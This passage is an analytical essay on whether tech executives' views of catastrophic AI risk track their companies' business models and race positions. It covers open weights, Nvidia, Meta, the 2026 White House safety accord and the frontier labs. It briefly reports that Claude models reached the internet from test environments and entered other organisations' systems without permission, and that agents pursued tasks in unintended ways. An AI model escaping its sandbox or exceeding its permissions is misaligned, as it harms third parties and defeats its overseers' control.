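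The bill's sponsors met part of the objection. They limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's own control, and they shifted responsibility to anyone who spent $10 million or more on modifying a model. Meta still opposed the bill, but this doesn't show that the objection was a pretext. The amended text left the original developer responsible for cheaper modifications, such as stripping out a model's safeguards.

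Other companies' positions on the bill didn't line up neatly with whether their models were open or closed. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, also opposed it. Anthropic said after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk, whose company had released an open-weight model that spring, supported it. A particular threat to open weights may explain the strength of Meta's opposition, but most large developers disliked the bill for reasons unrelated to open weights. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024.

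Meta and Mistral, the two best-known Western open-weight developers, have since responded differently to European rules. The EU's guidelines for general-purpose models include exemptions for open-source releases, but not for models that the EU considers a systemic risk. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* notes that Meta refused to sign the accompanying code of practice. Mistral signed it, including the chapter on systemic risk. Signing may benefit Mistral more because it is a European company that sells to European governments, so its signature is weak evidence of what Mensch believes. But it does show that an open-weight developer can accept at least some rules about severe risk.

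In the United States, the July 2026 letter asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and called for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Applying that standard to catastrophic risk would mean waiting for a catastrophe before acting, though it is sensible for fraud or defamation, where the harm shows up quickly and the law can catch up.

### LeCun's charge against Amodei

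LeCun has accused Amodei of the opposite, exaggerating the risks. Reacting to a clip of the 2023 Senate hearing, he wrote on X on 22 November 2026 that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and that Amodei wanted to stay in control. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, quotes the post and says that Amodei had not publicly replied three days later.

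Amodei's full testimony is milder than LeCun's summary of it. He told the senators that open source was good for most of science, that smaller models were not seriously dangerous, and that the risks from the open models released up to then were "relatively limited". He was worried about the trend, because he expected frontier models to pose biological risks within two or three years. He did not ask for a ban, but he said that large companies releasing expensive models should have different obligations from small developers, and that senators should challenge advocates of release to find safeguards that users couldn't get round. Such obligations would most obviously have affected Meta. Amodei also said that he strongly agreed with Yoshua Bengio, who had just made a similar argument to the committee. Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, had advocated open source for his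 whole career and had no product to protect.

LeCun has a better case on GPT-2. OpenAI, where Amodei then helped to lead research, at first released only a smaller version and said that the full model could flood the internet with deceptive text. Cornell researchers later found that people rated the credibility of a mid-sized version's output at 6.72 out of 10 and the full model's at 6.91, according to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the quarrel. So the warning was overdone. But it concerned fake news rather than catastrophe, and OpenAI published the full model that November, which a company campaigning to outlaw open models would be unlikely to do.

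Amodei had answered the general accusation four months before LeCun's post. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American models, and officials considered restricting Chinese models. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, which Amodei wrote, says the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or hostile armies, and acknowledged that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition.

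Anthropic would have been among the companies to gain from the ban, so his opposition to it counts in his favour, but only modestly, because by then almost every other large AI company had signed the open letter and critics were asking why Anthropic hadn't. He proposed instead to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's) and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. All three would probably help Anthropic's business. A testing rule that applied to every company could still block mainly open releases, because a closed lab can fix a failed test by adding a safeguard that users can't remove. The law he outlined in November raises the same problem. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says it would let an agency block models whose safeguards hadn't kept up with their capabilities.

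Amodei replies that tests should decide whether open models are riskier, and that new training methods may make them safer. This is reasonable, but a weaker version of LeCun's charge still holds. Although Amodei has not asked for a ban on open models, he favours rules that might prevent the release of the most capable ones.

An anonymous source has made a more serious allegation. According to PPC Land's summary of a 20 July Axios report, the source said that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies bring the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. The source named no lab. Records of such meetings, if released, would be much stronger evidence of motive than anything in the public testimony.

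LeCun's account of Amodei's motives isn't consistent. In October he called Amodei "deluded", and in the November exchange he described effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, as a messianic cult that "basically owns Anthropic". Both descriptions imply that Amodei believes his own warnings. If so, the warnings are not a trick to protect Anthropic's market, though they could still be wrong and could still have that effect.

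### Companies that do not fit

OpenAI and Google both signed the July letter in favour of open models, which suggests that a stake in closed models isn't enough to make executives call for limits on open ones. This left Anthropic alone among the frontier labs in "defending the business model all three companies still depend on", in the words of Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared a government that picks which models companies can offer, after officials effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. Signing was also easy because the letter didn't oblige anyone to release an open model.

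Leaders who warn of catastrophe don't always keep their weights private. OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Altman had delayed them for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks, and concluded that even then it fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Willison notes that OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights in July 2026, and that within days its chief scientist, Pachocki, signed another calling for tools to pace frontier development.

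OpenAI and xAI could have feared catastrophe and still released these models, which were weaker than their best. Because the models were weaker, they also took little revenue from the products the companies were selling, so the releases provide little evidence of whether caution or commercial interest drove the companies' decisions. Stronger evidence would come from a lab that feared catastrophe but published its best model anyway, or one that believed there was no danger but kept all its models closed without a commercial reason.

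Chinese developers fit least well with the idea that releasing open weights leads companies to deny risk. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has released many open-weight models, and in May 2024 it signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company can't keep severe risks below an agreed limit. DeepSeek's researchers warned in their 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model that further training by users could undo a public model's safety protections. Neither statement is a prediction of catastrophe, and a promise with no penalty for breaking it is weak evidence of what the company believes. But these companies had at least as much reason as Mistral to say that open release carries no risk, and they said otherwise. Their leaders also answer to a government with its own views on AI, which makes their statements and silences harder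 to interpret.

### Concentrated power and outside scrutiny

Some of the case for open weights doesn't depend on who profits from it. LeCun argues that people will increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and that a few companies shouldn't decide what languages, values and interests those assistants serve. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that when the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, he compared the decision to banning the printing press. He was defending access to the closed products of a company he despises, which suggests that his concern about control of knowledge is sincere. As the founder of a European start-up, however, he also had some interest in foreigners keeping access.

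Amodei also fears concentrated power. According to the July post, his greatest concern is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He and LeCun disagree about whose power is the problem. Wide release is a good defence against a few American companies controlling everyone's assistants, but it would not stop an army from training its own model in secret, and may help that army if it can build on published work.

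The argument that releasing weights makes AI safer by inviting scrutiny comes from open-source software, where many outsiders read the code, find mistakes and fix them. It only partly applies to AI. Access to the weights lets independent researchers study a model far more closely than they could through a chat window, and check the company's safety claims. But weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. When someone finds a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone stop using the old one, including people who want to exploit the flaw.

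The signatories of the July letter add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Their examples come from cybersecurity, and the letter doesn't mention biological weapons. The argument is strongest in cybersecurity because a model that finds a vulnerability can often help fix it before anyone exploits it. Amodei doubts that this holds for biology. He thinks someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence takes years even when everything goes well, as it did with the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

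## What do chip sales, advertising and enterprise contracts give executives reason to say?

Open-weight releases bring in little money by themselves, and most of the companies that make them earn their money from other products. Nvidia sells chips, Meta sells advertising, and Microsoft sells software to organisations. A slowdown would hurt a chip seller more than the other two, so if income explains what executives say about catastrophic risk, Nvidia's Huang should be the most dismissive of the three leaders. He is, but income explains much less of what the leaders of advertising and software companies say.

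### Chips

Chips last for years, so Nvidia's sales depend less on how much people use AI than on how fast its customers add computing power. In an invented example, the industry runs ten million chips and buys seven million a year, two million to replace old ones and five million to expand. If customers halved their expansion, their total computing power would still grow by a quarter, but chip sales would drop by 36%, to 4.5 million. If they stopped expanding, sales would drop by 71%, even if every existing chip stayed in full use.

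Nvidia's investors are betting that data-centre construction will continue. Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, puts the company's value at $5 trillion, and according to a TechCrunch headline that month, Huang explained why it would grow by 70% the next year. A slowdown might cost Nvidia less than the example suggests. Amodei wants to pace the development of the most capable models, not stop data-centre construction, and labs that trained less could use their chips to serve more customers or run safety tests, though Huang can't be sure they would.

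Nvidia's business also gives Huang a reason not to belittle AI. The investor Michael Burry argues that large language models are not general intelligence, so there is nothing meaningful left to slow down, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang could hardly say the same, because customers who believed him would buy fewer chips. A technology that is immensely powerful and entirely manageable suits Nvidia, and Huang describes AI in roughly those terms. He is leading a push to rename it "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, although Altman uses nearly the same word for something that people might fail to control.

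As early as November 2023, in a *New Yorker* profile that Lovely quotes, Huang said that he had never once worried about the technology and that "all it's doing is processing data". He also told an audience that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop", a condition that matters more now that labs use AI to help build its successors. Nvidia was already the main supplier to the AI boom in 2023, so these remarks don't help distinguish his beliefs from his interests the way Zuckerberg's 2016 remark does.

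### Huang's case against the warnings

In September 2026 Huang stated his position several times in ten days. On the 14th he took a phone call from Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and, according to TechCrunch's headline, told the president that they would not let a slowdown happen. The next day, at a Salesforce conference, he said, "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations". He advised companies to "run as fast as you can" but to pause if they ever felt AI was not in control.

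Huang's reasoning appears more fully in Сизов (2026), *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the speech. Huang argued that AI, though complicated, is only a computing system, so making it safe is a job for engineers, not lawyers. He said a company that isn't confident in a product should not release it, and that the market will punish one that does.

Market pressure works well when a bad product harms the buyer, who can then buy from someone else. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers, and no company could afford to compensate them, so neither lost sales nor lawsuits would make developers careful enough. Some accidents also happen before a product is on sale. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from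 test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Huang's advice to pause would cover these cases, but the company deciding whether to pause would lose money by doing so.

In the CBS interview of 20 September, Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% but called safety concerns legitimate. Hong also quotes him as saying, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Amodei could have said the same, but he and Huang differ over who should decide how fast is too fast.

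Huang also told CBS that the labs don't really want more laws: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He was wrong about the first part, since Amodei and Altman have both called for heavier regulation. He was right about the second, since Amodei had asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" from competition law so that labs could coordinate on safety standards. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because such agreements tend to raise prices. Labs that agreed to train less might also buy fewer chips, so Nvidia has an unusually direct interest in keeping the law as it is. A competition lawyer with no financial interest in chip sales might still worry about the waiver.

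Three days later the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, who puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions were "hurtful", partly because they might scare young people out of going to college. Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself had called estimates like his a "wild guess". Huang has a point about false precision, but it also applies to his own forecast, because no research shows that the chance of the world ending within four years is exactly zero, though it may be very small.

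He added that the doomsayers' track record was "literally horrible". The failure of past extinction forecasts proves little, because nobody would be around to check one that came true. Smaller predictions are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. The warning about GPT-2 was overdone, but safety researchers also warned for years that AI agents would pursue their tasks in unintended ways, and during 2026 some did.

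### The Senate hearing

On 3 December Huang testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls. Senators from both parties pressed him about Nvidia chips that may have reached China (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang had accused the labs of ulterior motives in September, and Senator Elizabeth Warren now made a similar accusation against him. She said that he had spent years raising Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

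Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), doesn't mention catastrophic risk. At a hearing about smuggled chips, that omission is not informative. He said that America must win the global AI competition and offered three principles:

- The world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology.
- The United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.
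- Open models are important to American innovation and can help researchers improve safety.

The first principle favours foreign sales, and the third favours many organisations running their own models on their own chips. Only the second might cost Nvidia anything, mainly when chips are scarce.

In his most useful admission, Huang wrote that while he was building the company he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". An executive facing hostile senators has good reason to plead inattention, since the alternative is that he knew. If the admission is true, he overlooked a danger that would have been expensive to notice, which is consistent with motivated reasoning but also with ordinary inattention. Overlooking smugglers also doesn't show that he has overlooked anything about extinction.

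### Advertising

An advertising company has less to fear from a slowdown. Meta and Google could keep showing advertisements to their users with the models they already have, and might even save money on chips. They have more reason to worry about public fear, which may lead lawmakers to restrict the assistants both companies are building into their products. Advertising therefore gives executives some reason, though not a pressing one, to speak calmly about risk.

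That reason does not seem decisive, because the leaders of the two companies have taken different positions. Zuckerberg rejected a collective slowdown in September. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google's AI lab, DeepMind, posted that "Dario's essay points towards the right path forward", according to Slashdot's roundup. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that at some point humanity "loses control of the technology it's developing". The programme's narrator took him to mean disinformation and fake images, so the remark is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than it looks.

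Hassabis runs a laboratory, not an advertising business, and Google, unlike Meta, sells access to closed models. Someone who thinks advertising makes executives sceptical of catastrophic risk could cite these facts to explain why he doesn't fit the theory, but the explanation would then be his job or the sale of closed models instead of advertising.

Hassabis and Zuckerberg also seem to have disagreed about the danger before either had a chatbot to sell. In the passage from *Genius Makers* that Lovely quotes, Metz writes that DeepMind's founders refused to sell their lab without a guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee their most advanced AI. Zuckerberg balked at this, and the lab went to Google in 2014. The disagreement may have helped decide which company Hassabis works for. If so, the link between the two men's views and their companies would reflect selection rather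 than the influence of advertising revenue.

Opinions differ within Google as well. By several accounts Lovely has collected, its co-founder Larry Page thinks that AI could end humanity and has dismissed efforts to prevent this as "speciesist". Advertising made Page rich and pays for Hassabis's research, yet they have drawn very different conclusions. A large advertising income probably lets a leader hold almost any view of AI, because the company doesn't depend on customers or investors sharing it.

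### The White House accord

Although Zuckerberg opposed a collective slowdown, he was the main author of the safety pledge that the industry signed on 29 September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang, who helped gather support, and sent a draft to the other executives. Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

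The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
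3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties, deadlines or new legal duties, though its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some companies were already taking some of the steps. It also quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

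Basu sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nothing in them would slow anyone down. An executive might write the same text to head off pacing and new laws, or out of a sincere belief that audits were the right answer to the danger. The industry also wanted a rapid expansion of data centres, which Trump backed on the same day as the accord, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

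It is still odd that Zuckerberg asks companies to check whether their models behave as intended, since in 2024 he called most scenarios of unintended catastrophe science fiction. He may have changed his mind after Meta's own testing incident, or he may have wanted a text that Amodei would sign. His accord also deserves the suspicion that critics direct at Amodei's proposals. If Congress made it law, it could burden smaller competitors more than Meta, because an audit team and a board committee cost Meta very little but would be a serious expense for a start-up.

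Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both came to the lunch, where Huang and others questioned Amodei privately about his warnings. *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, on the guest list, but Palantir is not among the six signatories either. Whether a company signed doesn't show how worried its executives are, since Huang signed despite seeing no need for new rules, and Microsoft had two weeks earlier published a 37-page manual on how it develops its models and expects them to behave.

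### Enterprise sales

A company that sells AI to other organisations would probably lose little from a slowdown at first, because its customers are still working out how to use the models they have. It would lose more later if those customers were waiting for better models.

It is harder to predict what the leaders of a company that sells AI to businesses should say about danger. A bank choosing a supplier wants a model that won't leak its data or make expensive mistakes, and talk of the end of humanity is unlikely to help a salesman win the contract. But the bank's head of security may prefer a supplier that discloses its failures and holds back risky features. A global catastrophe would hurt the bank along with everyone else, whichever supplier it chose, so the care it pays for is care with its own data and systems. Warnings about humanity's future will therefore win contracts only if buyers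 take them as a sign that the company is careful in general.

Nadella has sounded mostly calm about catastrophic risk but has not dismissed it. In a February 2023 interview that Lovely transcribes, he said, "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem", and proposed using powerful models first where people are unquestionably in charge. Four months later he said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, because it would bring abundance. In September 2026, according to Slashdot, he endorsed broader testing by outsiders in a memo to staff and warned that companies must take time to make the technology safe. The memo may show more of what he thinks than a television interview would, though as head of such a large company he must expect his memos to leak.

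Bezos was more dismissive, calling the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018 and saying in December 2023 that AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them. He no longer runs Amazon day to day, so his opinions are a poor guide to what its current managers believe. Amazon also has a financial stake in the success of Anthropic, the company best known in the industry for warning about AI risk. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business.

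Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses and governments, has opposed Anthropic's position most openly. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told The Times that Amodei's plan for joint standards was a "cartel by any other name" and accused the big labs of using fear as a pretext for bending competition rules. Cohere has an obvious interest in opposing the plan, because larger rivals would be writing standards that it might have to follow. His objection is still a good one however dangerous AI is, because companies could use even a real danger to justify a cartel.

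IBM and Palantir are harder to classify. Both companies, along with Nvidia and Cohere, signed voluntary commitments on testing with the Biden administration in September 2023, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. There was no penalty for breaking those commitments, so we can learn about as much from them as from the 2026 accord. On the day of the lunch, Karp told CNBC that "we have to take responsibility for the dangers we're aware of". He could have meant almost any kind of danger, including those that concern the armies and intelligence agencies that buy Palantir's software.

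Anthropic sells to many of the same kinds of customers and warns more loudly than any of these companies. Cohere would have a strong reason to imitate Anthropic if visible caution reliably won contracts, and Anthropic would be under pressure to stop if caution drove customers away, but neither has changed its approach. The two may appeal to different buyers, or software buyers may care very little what a chief executive says about extinction. Either way, knowing that a company sells to businesses barely helps predict what its leader will say.

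### Twelve companies compared

The table gives each leader's most recent clear statement about the risk or how to handle it. Some statements are much older than others, and for IBM there is only a company commitment.

| Company | Main revenue | Open or closed models | Latest dated statement | Policy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Open | Huang, 23 September 2026: doom predictions are unscientific and "hurtful" | No new laws; enforce existing ones |
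| Meta | Advertising | Many open | Zuckerberg, 29 September 2026: the accord is "a start" | Voluntary audits; no collective slowdown |
| Google | Advertising, with a growing cloud business | Best models closed, smaller ones open | Hassabis, September 2026: Amodei's essay shows "the right path" | Backs Amodei's approach |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Mixed | Nadella, September 2026: companies must take time to make AI safe | More outside testing; no early limits on open models |
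| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | Mostly closed; also hosts other companies' models | Bezos, December 2023: AI is likelier to save people than destroy them | None stated with it |
| Cohere | Models for businesses and governments | Mixed | Gomez, September 2026: joint standards would be a cartel | No exemption from competition law |
| IBM | Software and consulting | Many open | Company commitment, September 2023 | Voluntary testing |
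| Palantir | Software for governments and businesses | Builds on other companies' models | Karp, 29 September 2026: take responsibility for known dangers | None stated with it |
| Anthropic | Model access, mainly for businesses | Closed | Amodei, November 2026: the frontier needs pacing | Laws on testing, embedded evaluators and pacing |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and model access | Mostly closed | Altman, 30 November 2026: people must stay in control | Shared limits on how far AI surpasses people |
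| SpaceX (xAI) | Launches and satellite internet | Mostly closed, some older ones open | Musk, September 2026: "Dario is right" | Backs pacing |
| Mistral | Hosting and support for its models | Many open | Mensch, October 2026: played down apocalyptic risks | No slowdown; regulate uses, not models |

Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and Cohere fit the charge that business interests drive scepticism about catastrophic risk, since each has something to lose from a slowdown or from rules that the biggest labs help to write. Anthropic and OpenAI fit the opposite charge, that business interests drive the warnings. Google is the clearest counterexample to the idea that advertising makes executives sceptical. Microsoft doesn't fit either charge well, because a seller of office software with a large stake in OpenAI could have reasons to reassure the public, support OpenAI's warnings or keep quiet. SpaceX earns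 most of its revenue from rockets and satellites, which don't obviously give Musk any reason to talk about extinction.

Some of these classifications are debatable. A reader could count Nadella's memo as a warning or as ordinary corporate prudence, and Karp's remark would fit either group. The companies also aren't independent, since Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic. And they differ in many ways besides revenue, such as size, country and the founder's temperament. Just four yes-or-no differences make 16 possible kinds of company, more than the number of companies in the table.

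With so few cases, it is also easy to find a pattern by luck. If six of the twelve leaders warned of catastrophe and six did not, an irrelevant feature shared by exactly six of the companies, such as logo colour, would have about a 4% chance of correctly sorting at least ten of the leaders (37 of the 924 ways of choosing six companies from twelve). Someone who tried 20 unrelated features of this kind would have a 56% chance of finding at least one that did so well. Critics who settled on a company's business model after hearing what its leader had said may have done something similar without noticing.

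Chip sales look like the best explanation in the table partly because Nvidia is the only chipmaker in it. A rule about chipmakers based only on Huang would fit whatever he said. Lisa Su of AMD and Hock Tan of Broadcom, whose companies also sell AI chips, were on the guest list for the White House lunch. A clear statement from either of them about catastrophic risk would test the rule better than another interview with Huang.

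## Does distance from the frontier predict an executive's view of the risk?

Critics have attributed executives' views on risk to their company's position in the AI race as well as to what it sells. An executive whose company is behind might play down catastrophic risk, because warnings about the newest models advertise the rival that built them, or might ask for a pause to gain time to catch up. The head of a leading company might want a pause to preserve its lead, or might oppose one because the company has the most to lose.

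| Position | Motive for wanting a slowdown | Motive for opposing one |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Freezes the lead | The leader has the most to lose |
| Behind | Gives time to catch up | Talk of danger advertises the rival's lead |

Because the theory offers a motive for every combination of distance from the frontier and view of the risk, it fits anything an executive could say, so nothing an executive says can count as evidence for it. To make the theory testable, a critic has to say in advance which combinations should be rare.

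### What a slowdown does to a lead

The critic also has to specify the kind of slowdown. Suppose company A is six points ahead of company B on some scale of capability and each gains two points a month, so B is three months behind. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the gap stays at six points but B needs six months to cover it. If a rule bars everyone from going beyond A's present level, B catches up in three months. If only A stops, and does so for six weeks, it loses half its lead.

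*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes between speed limits, safety gates that companies must pass before developing further, and limits on inputs such as computing power. Of these, a speed limit is best for the leading company. A safety gate stops the leading company first, although a large safety team may also help it get through first. Input limits favour whichever company gets the most from each chip.

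The plan Amodei published in September 2026 included limits on the rate of progress, which the leading company would be expected to favor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, with two consecutive profitable quarters and an upcoming stock market listing. He thought Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." He also expected Anthropic to revise any of its proposals that got in its way.

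In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The delay fits the freeze-the-lead theory less well, because a leader who cared only about staying ahead would have waited for a rule that bound everyone. But Anthropic already had an unreleased model better than anything it was selling, so its customers may not notice the delay for some time.

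### Who is ahead

Ideally, someone other than the competing companies would rank them. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score for general ability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4.

Anthropic has calculated scores for late 2026 with its own version of the index. It gave its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and it tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the public one. The three-point difference is also smaller than the margin of error on the Gemini score. The safest reading is that Anthropic, OpenAI and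 Google are all at the front, with xAI, Meta, Mistral and Cohere some way behind.

### Musk in 2023 and 2026

Musk has twice supported a slowdown in AI development while he was behind the leading labs. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada earlier that month, and in April he said that he was starting late but wanted to offer a third option besides OpenAI and Google.

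The catch-up theory fits this case very well. The letter Musk signed set a ceiling at the level of GPT-4, which helps companies below it, and xAI was so far below that the pause would not have slowed it. Even Grok-1, which xAI announced in November 2023, was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own account.

The theory explains Musk's opinion of the danger less well. In August 2014, before OpenAI existed and when he had no lab of his own, he wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Gibson reports that he made the same comparison in September 2026. In between, he helped found OpenAI, left its board and became its competitor. His view of the risk barely changed even though his position in the race changed several times, so the race probably didn't produce that view. The race may well have influenced what he wanted done about the risk, and when.

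Musk's support for Amodei in 2026 is harder to explain as an attempt to catch up, because a limit on the pace of AI development that also applied to xAI would have kept it behind for longer. But his three-word statement, "Dario is right," didn't commit xAI to anything. The real test would be whether he supported someone else's call for a pause while running the leading lab, and he has never been in that position.

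### The other companies behind

Three more leaders of companies behind the frontier have taken the opposite side from Musk. Zuckerberg rejected a collective slowdown, Mensch said Mistral would not slow down, and Gomez of Cohere called joint standards a cartel.

Suppose a critic had predicted that an executive who is behind will back a slowdown 80% of the time, compared with 50% if position makes no difference. Musk's support would multiply the odds in favour of this catch-up theory by 1.6, and each of the three refusals would multiply them by 0.4, so the four cases together would cut the odds to about a tenth of what they were. The same cases would raise the odds of the rival theory, that executives who are behind oppose a slowdown 80% of the time, but only by a factor of about 1.6, since Musk's support counts heavily against it. Even that overstates the evidence for the rival theory, because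 all three who refused have commercial reasons to do so that are unrelated to their place in the race.

Zuckerberg has also suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to running its products. Leicht mentions the cynical reading, that Meta is generally better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. If that is right, Meta would be giving up the part of the race it was losing anyway, and its executives could make that choice whatever they believe about the danger of AI.

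The pattern is more consistent among executives at the frontier labs. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all supported slowing AI development, which fits the idea that executives whose companies are ahead want to keep their lead. It also fits the idea that their beliefs about AI came before their business interests, since anyone who expected early on that AI would become extremely powerful had reason both to start a lab and to fear what it might build.

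### What the leaders can see

Leaders of frontier labs might also worry more because they see models months before the public does, along with failures that their companies may never publish.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some idea of the gap between the company's unreleased and released models. The figures, which 机器之心 sets out in full, include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The September model scored 181.8 on Anthropic's index, above every model the company had released by early December, and the November model scored 186.3. Amodei may therefore have already been using a system that the public still hasn't seen when he called for pacing on 12 September, while Huang and Mensch were judging the technology from the models on sale.

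Access to internal information can explain the timing of Amodei's appeal better than it explains his fear. Amodei recalls in his second essay that he was already working on AI risk in 2016, when there was no secret model to frighten him. Such access doesn't always produce alarm either. Zuckerberg opposed a collective slowdown even though he has his own lab, which has disclosed a testing incident.

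Outsiders with the same access as executives could show whether the executives' views come from what they know or from their financial interests. If evaluators who hold no shares in Anthropic examine its unreleased models and become as worried as Amodei, the models explain his worry better than his shares do. Anthropic has promised evaluators this access. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent, because people who work inside Anthropic for a fifth of what its employees earn will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. His objection would be weaker if a government paid the evaluators and Anthropic couldn't dismiss them.

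### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to pace frontier development but disagree about how to measure it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed on 22 November that labs agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and Kaplan replied on 4 December.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. On OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own code, GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from about 40% to 47%.

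Small changes in loss may matter a great deal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50% in the same terms, though he doesn't know what they will be. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times faster than before. At that rate, the unreleased model's successors would take about two and a half months to get from 0.732 to 0.70.

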